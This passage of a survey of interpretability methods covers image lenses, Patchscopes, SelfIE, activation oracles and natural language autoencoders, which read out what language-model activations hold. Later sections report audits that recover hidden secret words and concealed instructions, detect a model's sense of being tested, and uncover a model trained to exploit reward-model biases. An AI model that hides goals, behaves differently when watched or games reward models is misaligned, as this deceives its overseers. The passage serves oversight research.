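|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (15 questions) | 10, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Show-o2 (15) | 10, 12 | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 0, 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 (14) | 10, 13 | 0, 13 | 0, 6 | 4, 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 (12) | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 0, 6 | not tested |

At the last word of the description, pictures did much better than text lenses, but layer R suits the image generator and not the text lenses. In BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0, layer R is an early layer, where text lenses are weak. In Show-o2, it is the last layer, where text lenses mostly show the next token.

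At later positions, the methods agreed closely in SenseNova-U1. The J-lens found the object for all 14 questions, and the pictures showed it for 13 of them. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found it for 8 of 12 questions and the pictures showed it for only one, so for at least seven questions the object was readable only as text. Some text matches may be luck, since the count takes the best of many positions and layers, but the pictures were counted the same way.

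Perhaps the simple rescaling doesn't convert late activations into a form that layer 9 can use. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liquid, another unified model, still drew the object for up to 11 of 13 questions when late activations were inserted at its layer 6.

The pronoun test gives another reason not to treat a missing picture as missing information, because how well the generator could draw the object was largely separate from whether the model could name it. BAGEL named the right object for 78% of a larger set of pronoun texts, but drew both objects correctly in only 2% of pairs. Braun and colleagues then trained small additions to its early layers so that the activation at "it" would produce the right picture. Success with pictures rose to 86%, while accuracy in words was 74%. Training on written answers instead raised accuracy in words to 97% and left success with pictures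 at 2%.

In Show-o2, training of this kind affected answers. The model had to answer questions about stories, such as what colour white bread was after someone put it in a toaster. Training towards correct pictures raised the share of right answers from 36% to 50%. After training towards wrong pictures it was 35%, although the pictures changed. In HunyuanImage-3.0, training towards wrong pictures raised the share almost as much as training towards correct ones, so the gain there can't come mainly from what the pictures showed.

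### Separating the activation from the decoder

The simplest control is to run the decoder without the activation. When Braun and colleagues put the word, such as "animal", in the drawing prompt, the unnamed object appeared for 3% of questions, versus 33% with the V-Lens. This suggests that the V-Lens images weren't just the generator's usual picture of the word.

An empty input also sets a baseline for scores. Image generators usually fill short prompts up to a fixed length with padding tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025) keeps the activations of interest, replaces the rest with neutral ones from a prompt of nothing but padding, and examines what the generator draws. In the generator FLUX, pictures from padding alone had a similarity of 0.10 to the text of the real prompt, compared with 0.33 for pictures from the full prompt. But their similarity to the full prompt's picture was 0.46, on a scale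 where identical pictures score 1. A similarity of 0.5 between an early layer's picture and the final one would therefore mean very little, because it is barely above this baseline.

FLUX also changes the text activations as it generates an image. Padding positions that initially held almost no information about the prompt gained related content during generation. An interpretation of text activations based on such a generator's images can therefore include information that the generator added.

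Speech decoders can produce coherent text from audio that contains no speech. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studied recordings where Whisper did this. A linear probe on the decoder's activations at layers 10 to 28 distinguished these recordings from speech with 100% accuracy, though the transcripts gave no sign of the difference.

Glazer and colleagues also compared Whisper with Qwen2-Audio, which combines the same encoder with a much larger language model as its decoder. In 700 artificial recordings, the speaker said an unexpected word that sounded like an expected one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper made errors that fitted the context in 153 recordings, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. Since the two share an encoder, the additional errors must come from the decoder, though the researchers found that some of the bias towards expected words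 arises in the encoder.

Generating several images from one activation, each from different noise, can also help. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) argues that the representation contains the features that stay constant across the images and not those that vary. But its generator was trained on the representation being read, and the paper checked that encoding the images recovered that representation. If a generator wasn't trained on the representation being read, a constant feature may come from the generator instead. For "A black bird and a green bear", Deep Floyd drew a black bear from every layer, perhaps because the phrase "black bear" is so common. Comparing images from different activations can reveal features that the generator adds.

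The decoder may also be completing a partial description, which is harder to rule out. The activation at "animal" might contain only "very large" and "lives on land", and the generator might draw an elephant because that is the best match. Writing in the word "animal" doesn't test this, because it also removes the description. Braun and colleagues came closer with a control that removed the sentence naming the two objects and kept only clauses such as "She sheared it". Show-o2 still drew the intended object in 27 of 90 pictures. Its text layers may have inferred a sheep from the verb, or the activation may have held only something like "woolly animal" and the generator completed that as a sheep.

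## Patchscopes and SelfIE: asking the model to describe its own activation

The V-Lens inserts an activation into a drawing prompt. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert activations into text prompts instead. They reuse the whole language model, and the readout can be a sentence. Neither method needs training, but as a result the model receives a kind of input it never learned to describe, and small choices about how to insert the activation can change the readout completely.

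### How the insertion works

In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues run the chat model Vicuna 13B on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the activation h at the last token, at layer ℓ = 6. They write an inspection prompt that lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with the placeholder "x". They run the model on this prompt and, at layer ℓ* = 6, replace the activation at the placeholder's position i* with h. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model continues the list by describing Diana as the first wife of Prince Charles.

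The two layers don't have to match. For any choice of ℓ*, the model's prediction at the placeholder is

softmax(W_U norm(h + F_(ℓ*+1) + … + F_L))

where F_k is what layer k adds at that position. If ℓ* is the last layer L, nothing follows h in the sum and the formula is the logit lens. The wording of the inspection prompt then has no effect, because only attention in later layers could bring it in. At any lower ℓ*, the added terms depend on both h and the inspection prompt, which makes it possible to ask a question but also gives the prompt a way to influence the answer.

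After an activation is moved to a new prompt, the model can no longer attend to the source text. In the Diana example, it cannot see the word "Diana", so the name must come from h or from the model's own knowledge. The readouts from layers 1 and 2 were "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. Layer 5 gave a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 gave Diana. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret this as the last token gradually incorporating information from the earlier words. That is plausible, but Diana is the person most texts associate with the title, so layer 6 could hold a clearer version of "Princess of Wales" and the model could supply the name.

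### What the first experiments found

To compare Patchscopes with lenses, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an inspection prompt that lists several random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. This pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever token the inserted activation stands for. From layer 10 upward, in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Patchscopes matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens did. It also beat a learned affine map, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers it was no better than the logit lens.

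Patchscopes calls its baseline affine map a tuned lens, but fits it by least squares to the last layer's activations, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on the output distribution. The comparison may therefore understate what a tuned lens can do. The Patchscopes method also runs all of the model's remaining layers, which no lens does. The result mainly shows that from layer 10 on, those layers can often produce the original prediction from one activation without access to the original text.

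In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether Patchscopes could extract specific facts. They took the activation at the end of a name in ordinary text and inserted it into a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They then compared the answers from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with those of a probe on 12 kinds of facts. Patchscopes did significantly better on six kinds and significantly worse on one. For the chief executive of a company, for example, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 5% for the probe.

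However, the scoring favoured Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of ℓ*, so Patchscopes had one attempt per layer while the probe had a single guess. The probe could choose only among answers from its training examples, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples in total. Since few companies share a chief executive, the probe had almost no chance on the task of naming a company's chief executive.

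The same kind of scoring affects the most striking result, in which patching repaired failed reasoning. Vicuna 13B often fails to name the current chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic Script, although it can answer each half of the question. The researchers took the activation at the end of the phrase describing the company and substituted it for the activation at the last word of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when they asked the model to think step by step. But a question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers worked, and the model has 40 layers, so each question got up to 1,600 attempts. The step-by-step answers were also limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

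Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, for open-ended descriptions. Their inspection prompt contains five placeholders followed by a request to summarize the message. They insert the same activation at all five, usually at layer 3 of the 80-layer Llama-2 70B chat model. In a quantitative test using descriptions of events in a text-based game, they gave the model only the activation at an object's last mention and asked which of two states the object was in at the end. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the source layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. This is respectable for a method without training, but guessing would give about 50%.

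Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often keeps writing after it has described the activation. If the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only the mountain. They therefore give each token t_k of the readout a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(t_k | prompt, earlier tokens, h inserted) − P(t_k | prompt, earlier tokens, nothing inserted)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.80 with the activation and 0.01 without it, giving it a score of 0.79. After "Mount Everest is a", the word "popular" might have a probability of 0.30 with the activation and 0.28 without it, a score of 0.02. A low score therefore identifies a word that merely continues the sentence.

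A high relevancy score means that a word depends on the inserted activation, but the activation may not have contained that word. For example, "Paris" would get a high score in the prompt "The capital of X is" even if the activation held only "France", because the model can add its knowledge of the capital while processing the activation.

Chen and colleagues also used the readouts to change the model. Using a single request for instructions to make a petrol bomb, they updated layer 15 so that its activations no longer produced descriptions of harmful objects. The success rate of an unseen attack on 388 other harmful requests fell from 89% to 4%, and the model still answered 96% of the factual questions it could answer before. The readouts were evidently connected to something that affects the model's behaviour. However, an update that made the model more likely to refuse requests in general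 would also lower the success rate, and a test of factual recall wouldn't detect it.

### Prompt wording, layers and scale

The inspection prompt determines what kind of answer the model can give. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to features found by a sparse autoencoder in the small model Gemma 2B. One feature responds to words beginning with "Char". When they asked for the meaning of the inserted "word", the model gave definitions that fit "charity" or "charming", which did not reveal the spelling pattern. Asking the model to repeat the word four times worked better for this feature, because the answer then depended on the word's letters rather than its meaning.

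The wording can also affect whether the model answers at all. In the game experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 named neither of the two options in 27% of its answers, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When they named one, models of all three sizes tested were about equally accurate. A small model can therefore give a poor readout because it fails to follow instructions, even though the activation still contains the information.

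The target layer matters for two reasons. If the insertion comes too late, few layers remain to carry the information from the placeholder to the position where the model writes its answer. Chen and colleagues got the best results when they inserted below layer 20 of 80. A late insertion also leaves the original placeholder at all lower layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. With the source and target layers equal, Vicuna's readouts for "Paris Hilton" progressed from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then to the right person by layer 6. From layer 7 on, the model began to describe the placeholder "x" as a symbol for a variable. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and a reader might mistake it for the model forgetting Paris Hilton.

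Inserting at the very bottom avoids contamination, but it puts a middle-layer activation where the model normally receives a token embedding. Barez and colleagues warn about such mismatches, and vector length is one of the easiest to observe. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the model gave a range of contradictory explanations when the inserted vector was too short, and generic ones when it was too long, such as describing it as a phrase used to refer to something specific. A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the layers add vectors of length 10, an inserted vector of length 1 soon becomes a minor part of the sum, while one of length 1,000 hardly changes direction, so the layers can't process it properly.

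The best length differs between features, and bad lengths still produce fluent text. One feature in a Llama model responds to event-handling code, but three different lengths produced descriptions of a small hill, an alarm device and a formal meeting. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, chose this example because it is extreme, but it shows the danger of reading only one output.

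Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the length automatically. They scored each length by how closely the activation at the end of the inspection prompt resembled the feature, which should show whether the signal had arrived, minus a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word. The score helped to find good explanations but missed some failures. They also checked by hand 100 features for which the model's explanation seemed to disagree with an existing label, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few example texts. When a related meaning counted as correct, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label for 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21.

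The way the program runs may also affect the score. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that the same Patchscopes test on a Llama 3 model gave an average score of 0.38 when the runs were spread over several GPUs and 0.49 when they ran one after another. The paper attributes the difference to randomness in the computation, but random variation would normally raise some scores and lower others, and here the score rose on all six tasks, by 0.06 to 0.14. An unnoticed difference between the two versions of the code seems at least as likely. Either way, a difference of 0.11 is large enough to reverse many comparisons between methods.

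### When usual associations override the context

A language model is strongly biased toward the usual continuation of a text, and this bias can override the inserted activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with cases where the context contradicts a common association. In one example, the source text was "Here is a purple broccoli." They inserted the activations at "broccoli" in place of x in "The color of x is green or purple?" and counted the answer as faithful if it was "purple".

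The color test uses 1,146 object names, each paired with the two colors that appear most often with it in a large collection of web text. The source text always gave the object its second most common color. Each model then answered questions about the objects without any context, with the two colors offered in both orders. If a model chose the more common color both times, the object went into that model's biased set, which ranged from 166 objects for Llama-2 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B. Smaller tests cover gender, culture and age. For instance, the text may give a person a different religion from the one the model associates with their name.

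Patchscopes was less faithful on the biased color set than on the remaining objects in all four models, by 11.84% to 28.47%. On the biased set, it gave the color from the context in only 23% to 48% of cases. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The readouts on this set were therefore misleading, since they gave the wrong color more often than the right one.

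Some of these failures may come from the activation rather than the explainer, because the activation at "broccoli" might not always contain "purple". The researchers chose the layer for each model partly by where the logit lens most favored the color from the context, averaged over all objects. That average makes it likely that many of the activations contained the color, but some may not have.

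Their correction, BALOR, first measures what the model would answer from association alone. It runs the same question with the ordinary word in place of the inserted activation: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" If s(y) is the score of token y with the activation inserted, and s₀(y) its score with the ordinary word, the corrected score is

s′(y) = (1 + α) s(y) − α s₀(y)

where α sets the strength of the correction. A softmax then turns the corrected scores into probabilities. For longer answers, the researchers repeat this at every token. The more reliable version adds each chosen token to both prompts, so that the two don't drift apart.

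Take the broccoli question with invented scores. With the activation inserted, "green" scores 5 and "purple" 4, so of the two, "purple" has a probability of

1 / (1 + e¹) ≈ 0.27

With the ordinary word, "green" scores 6 and "purple" 2. The activation has therefore moved the model towards "purple", but not far enough to change its answer. With α = 1, the corrected scores are

green: 2 × 5 − 6 = 4

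purple: 2 × 4 − 2 = 6

and "purple" now has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. In general, the lead of "purple" over "green" is −1 + 3α, so any α above one third changes the answer.

The table shows the percentage of readouts that gave the color from the context, first with ordinary Patchscopes and then with BALOR. In the last column, the prompt gave examples of other objects with their less common colors and left the model to complete the sentence about x. The prompts for the other columns offered two options instead.

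| Model | Two options | Free completion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37 → 49 | 5 → 52 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 39 → 72 | 14 → 70 |
| Llama-3 8B | 23 → 56 | 11 → 48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48 → 73 | 18 → 69 |

BALOR recovers much of the lost information, although Llama-2 still only scores at chance when choosing between two options. Results on the other tasks vary more. On gender, Llama-3 8B rose from 0% to 54% with two options. With free completion, telling Llama-2 to use only evidence from the input gave 82%, compared with 38% for BALOR.

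These tests make the correction look safer than it is. The right answer was always the less common one, so a method could score well just by pushing the model away from its usual answer. Suppose the source text were only "Here is a broccoli", and the insertion conveyed the word slightly less clearly, so that "green" led by 2 points instead of 4. With α = 2, the corrected lead of "purple" would be −2 + 2 × (4 − 2) = 2, and BALOR would output "purple" even though the text never mentioned a color. The free completions are better evidence, because the model could choose any color and the correction also subtracts the score that "purple" gets from association. A direct test would apply BALOR to source texts that mention the usual color or no color.

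*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a different safeguard. Its method, Concept Lens, first generates candidate descriptions, then ranks them by how well they agree with the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write them. Common phrases therefore have no advantage in the ranking, but the method can only choose a concept that is among the candidates.

### Training only the insertion

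If the main problem is that activations arrive in an unfamiliar form, converting them to a better form should help even when the model itself stays the same. Pepper and colleagues tested this by training a small adapter, a function that transforms the activation before insertion. The simplest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a vector that is the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds up to 4,097 learned numbers. The adapter's output replaces the placeholder's embedding in a prompt that asks for the meaning of the placeholder, and training adjusts α and b to make the correct description more likely. All of the language model's weights stay frozen.

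Each training example pairs a vector with a description. In one dataset, the vectors are sparse autoencoder features and the descriptions are their existing labels. For another, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" each of 49,637 Wikipedia topics, saved an activation from layer 19 just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation over all topics. Claude wrote the topic descriptions.

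They tested the adapter on topics it had not seen in training by searching for the topic closest in meaning to the model's description. This was the correct topic 79% of the time with the simple adapter, 94% with a full matrix in place of α, and 1% without an adapter. Each method had six attempts, with vectors of different lengths. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they tested descriptions of features by having the model write texts to match each description and checking whether the feature became active. It did so for 70% of the texts with a slightly larger adapter and 48% without training. The labels the adapter had learned from reached 50%, or 60% with a choice of paraphrases. The adapter presumably did better than its labels because errors in individual labels partly average out over thousands of examples.

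The constant vector b accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's reduction in loss when predicting descriptions of features it had not seen in training. Similarly, nearly all of the tuned lens's gain in early layers came from a constant that used no information from the activation. The vector b helps partly by making the model imitate the style of the training labels. When the researchers inserted b alone, the model wrote generic descriptions in that style, and after training on labels in capital letters, it wrote in capitals.

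But style can't explain the results on topics. A constant vector gives the same description for every topic, so it could match almost none of them. The information that distinguishes topics must come from the activation, which the simple adapter can only rescale and shift by a fixed amount. The unchanged model could therefore already interpret these activations, and most of its failure on topics came from how they were inserted.

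This conclusion holds better for some kinds of activation than others. The simple adapter trained on features identified only 8% to 9% of topics. The full matrix trained on topics had success rates of 22% and 32% on two sets of features, compared with 30% and 36% without an adapter. More flexible adapters learn more about their training data, and what they learn can distort other inputs.

Pepper and colleagues also tried adapters on ordinary activations from questions that involve an unstated intermediate concept. Asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Llama-3.1-8B answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 91% of 500 such questions, at least one readout named the intermediate concept, compared with 56% without an adapter. But each question had thousands of readouts, with ten samples at each of many token positions in every layer. On questions where both methods succeeded,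 the concept appeared in only 4% of readouts with the adapter and 0.4% without it. The researchers knew to look for "Plato", but someone who didn't would have to pick it out from many other descriptions.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that adjusting the model's own weights with a small amount of training clearly improves on untrained self-explanation. This isn't always better than using an adapter, though. When Pepper and colleagues trained an explainer this way on the same data, it identified 82% of topics, compared with 83% for the full-matrix adapter at a single vector length. On features in the 8-billion-parameter model, it succeeded for 62% of the texts, compared with 59% for the simple adapter.

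## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders: training copies of the model as explainers

Pepper and colleagues' adapters changed only how an activation enters the explainer. Other researchers retrain the explainer itself, in two ways. An activation oracle is trained on questions about activations whose answers are known. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation, so it needs no known answers. Both write far more useful text than a model without this training, but both also make fluent claims that the activation does not support.

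### From LatentQA to activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the first of these approaches in 2024 under the name LatentQA. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a control prompt gives the model some property, such as a formal tone. Researchers save activations h from the model as it runs, and pair them with a question q and an answer a that follows from the control prompt. A copy of the model then learns to give the answer from the question and the activations, without seeing the control prompt. Training minimizes

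−Σ_k log P(a_k | q, a_1 … a_(k−1), h inserted)

where a_k is the k-th token of the answer. The explainer thus gets practice with a kind of input that Patchscopes presents to it cold. Whether the skill carries over to activations unlike those in training is less certain.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to get a general-purpose explainer. Their prompt states the layer number, then has one placeholder for each activation, then asks the question. If r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, early in the network, they replace it with

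r′ = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

This keeps the direction of h and discards its length, so the oracle never receives the badly scaled vectors that disrupted untrained explainers. The method adds h to r because overwriting r made activations grow excessively during training. If r and h are perpendicular, r′ has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of them.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind was LatentQA questions. The second was yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", made from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. This third task needs no labels, because the answers are already in the text. Including it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Training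 takes only about 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen's group then tried the oracles on fine-tuned models, although they had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle did only slightly better than the earlier tool (59% against 52%). Both earlier tools used the logit lens.

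The oracle could also take as input the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. From this, it could often identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An existing method did equally well but needed tuning for each model.

Results were weaker on invented biographies. Models learned six facts about each of 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to recover a fact from activations on a sentence that contained only the name. It succeeded about 14% of the time on the open models (5% without training) and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The activations may not have contained much information about these facts. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

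### Vague answers, invented answers and recovered text

Oracles were harder to use on questions about a model's reasoning. In an independent evaluation on Qwen3-32B in early 2026, about half of 77 answers were too generic to check, and others were specific but wrong. When asked for the result of a calculation, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true result was 138 or −8369.

Even a correct answer may reveal little beyond the nearby text, because an oracle trained to reconstruct that text can recover it from the activations and answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. The same evaluation tested for it with neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to", which the model had written both for complete problems and for problems with a missing fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on 53 of 54 phrases regardless of where they came from, and never identified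 the missing fact. However, the model itself may not have noticed that anything was missing, in which case the activations held no such information for the oracle to find.

In a fairer test, the model was evidently about to abandon a line of reasoning, and the oracle had to explain why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the evaluators removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. The oracle did better at detecting a slight push towards talking like a pirate, even before the change was visible in the model's writing.

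*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to the LatentQA data. The activations often don't contain the answers to its questions, so training rewards guessing. For the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

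They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained it on context prediction with text that the model itself had written, and doubled the strength of the insertion. In the perpendicular case, the doubling raises the cosine similarity between r′ and h from 0.71 to 0.89.

Bauer's group built a set of tests called AObench to measure the effect. The tasks include finding secret words, predicting the answer the model would give if interrupted, and detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One task presents the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, which they would not if the oracle were only recovering those tokens (text inversion). On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new dataset alone raised it to 0.310.

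Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and consider the oracle's greater specificity more useful. Specific answers can also be wrong in more ways, and the new dataset at first increased the number of invented details. The later changes raised the score for avoiding such details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Text inversion remains a concern because, in one early run, a model given the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though Bauer and colleagues do not consider a single run strong evidence.

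Some of the poor results came from how researchers had used the oracles. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle was 50% accurate because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was still higher in the sycophantic cases, and using that relative score to separate the two groups gave a result of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle also did better with more activations. When it had to explain why a model was about to change course, its average mark rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with fifty. It needed about twenty to match a model that just read the text.

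### Which answers to trust

An oracle's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a confidence measure that separates the two. They used the secret-word game because its answers can be scored without a judge, and they took 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

They compared five measures of confidence, three of which appear in the table. One is a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the oracle generates. Another is the share of the most common answer when the oracle answers the same question 20 times. The third compares the probabilities the oracle assigns to the 20 candidate words, without letting it write freely. The last three columns show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, again with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect.

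| Oracle | Accuracy in percent, free answer → candidate list | Stated number | Agreement | Candidate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 → 65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 → 53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 → 59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 → 55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The model's stated confidence is useless for judging whether an answer is right. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers is a much better guide. Bauer's group found the same on its own version of the game, where 47% of single answers were right. When at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of cases met that threshold.

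The candidate list more than doubled accuracy for two of the oracles. Nearly all wrong free-form answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. In about a third to a half of these cases, it still gave the true word a higher probability than any other candidate. So an oracle can extract information that its written answer doesn't show, because generic words get a higher probability as the next token.

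This doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what to look for, because the oracle can only pick the secret from a list that contains it. Accuracy also depends on which layer is read. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% at half the model's depth and 41% at three quarters. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of the oracles by checking which gave the most correct answers, which an auditor can't do without already knowing the secret.

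### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles can only train on questions with known answers, and researchers mostly know what a text contained, not how the model interpreted it. An NLA doesn't need these answers to train. Its explainer turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector ĥ. If ĥ is close to h, the text must have carried much of the information in h.

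Chalnev published a small version of this idea in March 2026 in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented a version they had developed independently and applied to Claude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

Both halves of their NLA have the architecture of the model under study. The explainer receives h in place of one token's embedding, in a prompt that asks for a description. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into ĥ. All activations are first scaled to length 1, and training minimizes

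loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

A copy of the model that hasn't yet been trained as an explainer writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation among its input embeddings, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next, with the last item always describing the end of the text. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so these lists are guesses about what a model might represent.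 The explainer learns to write the lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. This gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The explainer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages the explainer from drifting too far from its earlier style. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the FVE also rose, but the text became gibberish.

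The method takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens, so reading every position is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Uses in audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

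In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how learned features influence the output, supported this. In both cases, the explanations provided a hypothesis and other evidence supported it.

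Such confirmation is harder to get when the explanations concern what a model believes. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, Opus declined without mentioning any suspicion, but one explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that the model believed it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

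These percentages are useful only for comparison, because a transcript counts if any one of 50 sampled explanations mentions a test, and sampling more explanations would raise every percentage. Such mentions tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. They became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and less frequent when they steered it away. The steering result shows that an NLA can detect this idea when it is in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the idea was there without steering, since the researchers had put it there.

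Fraser-Taliente's group also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Opus had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the edit fully worked only about half the time.

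They made a similar edit in the odd-number test, where a reward for even numbers leads the model to answer 42. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't include the new answer or anything like it.

In a larger test, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, such as by putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained this version to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that score AI answers. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. The NLA's explainer began as a copy of the altered model, so its explanations may reflect the motive trained into its own weights as well as the activations.

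### How often the explanations are false

An NLA's claims about the input text are easy to check, and many are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the explainer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente's group had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims from an NLA for Opus 4.6. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that reappeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The group therefore reads explanations for recurring themes and doesn't rely on single details.

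On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Training should therefore reduce false claims, but their rate stayed about the same throughout. The difference was also too noisy to identify which claims in a single explanation were false.

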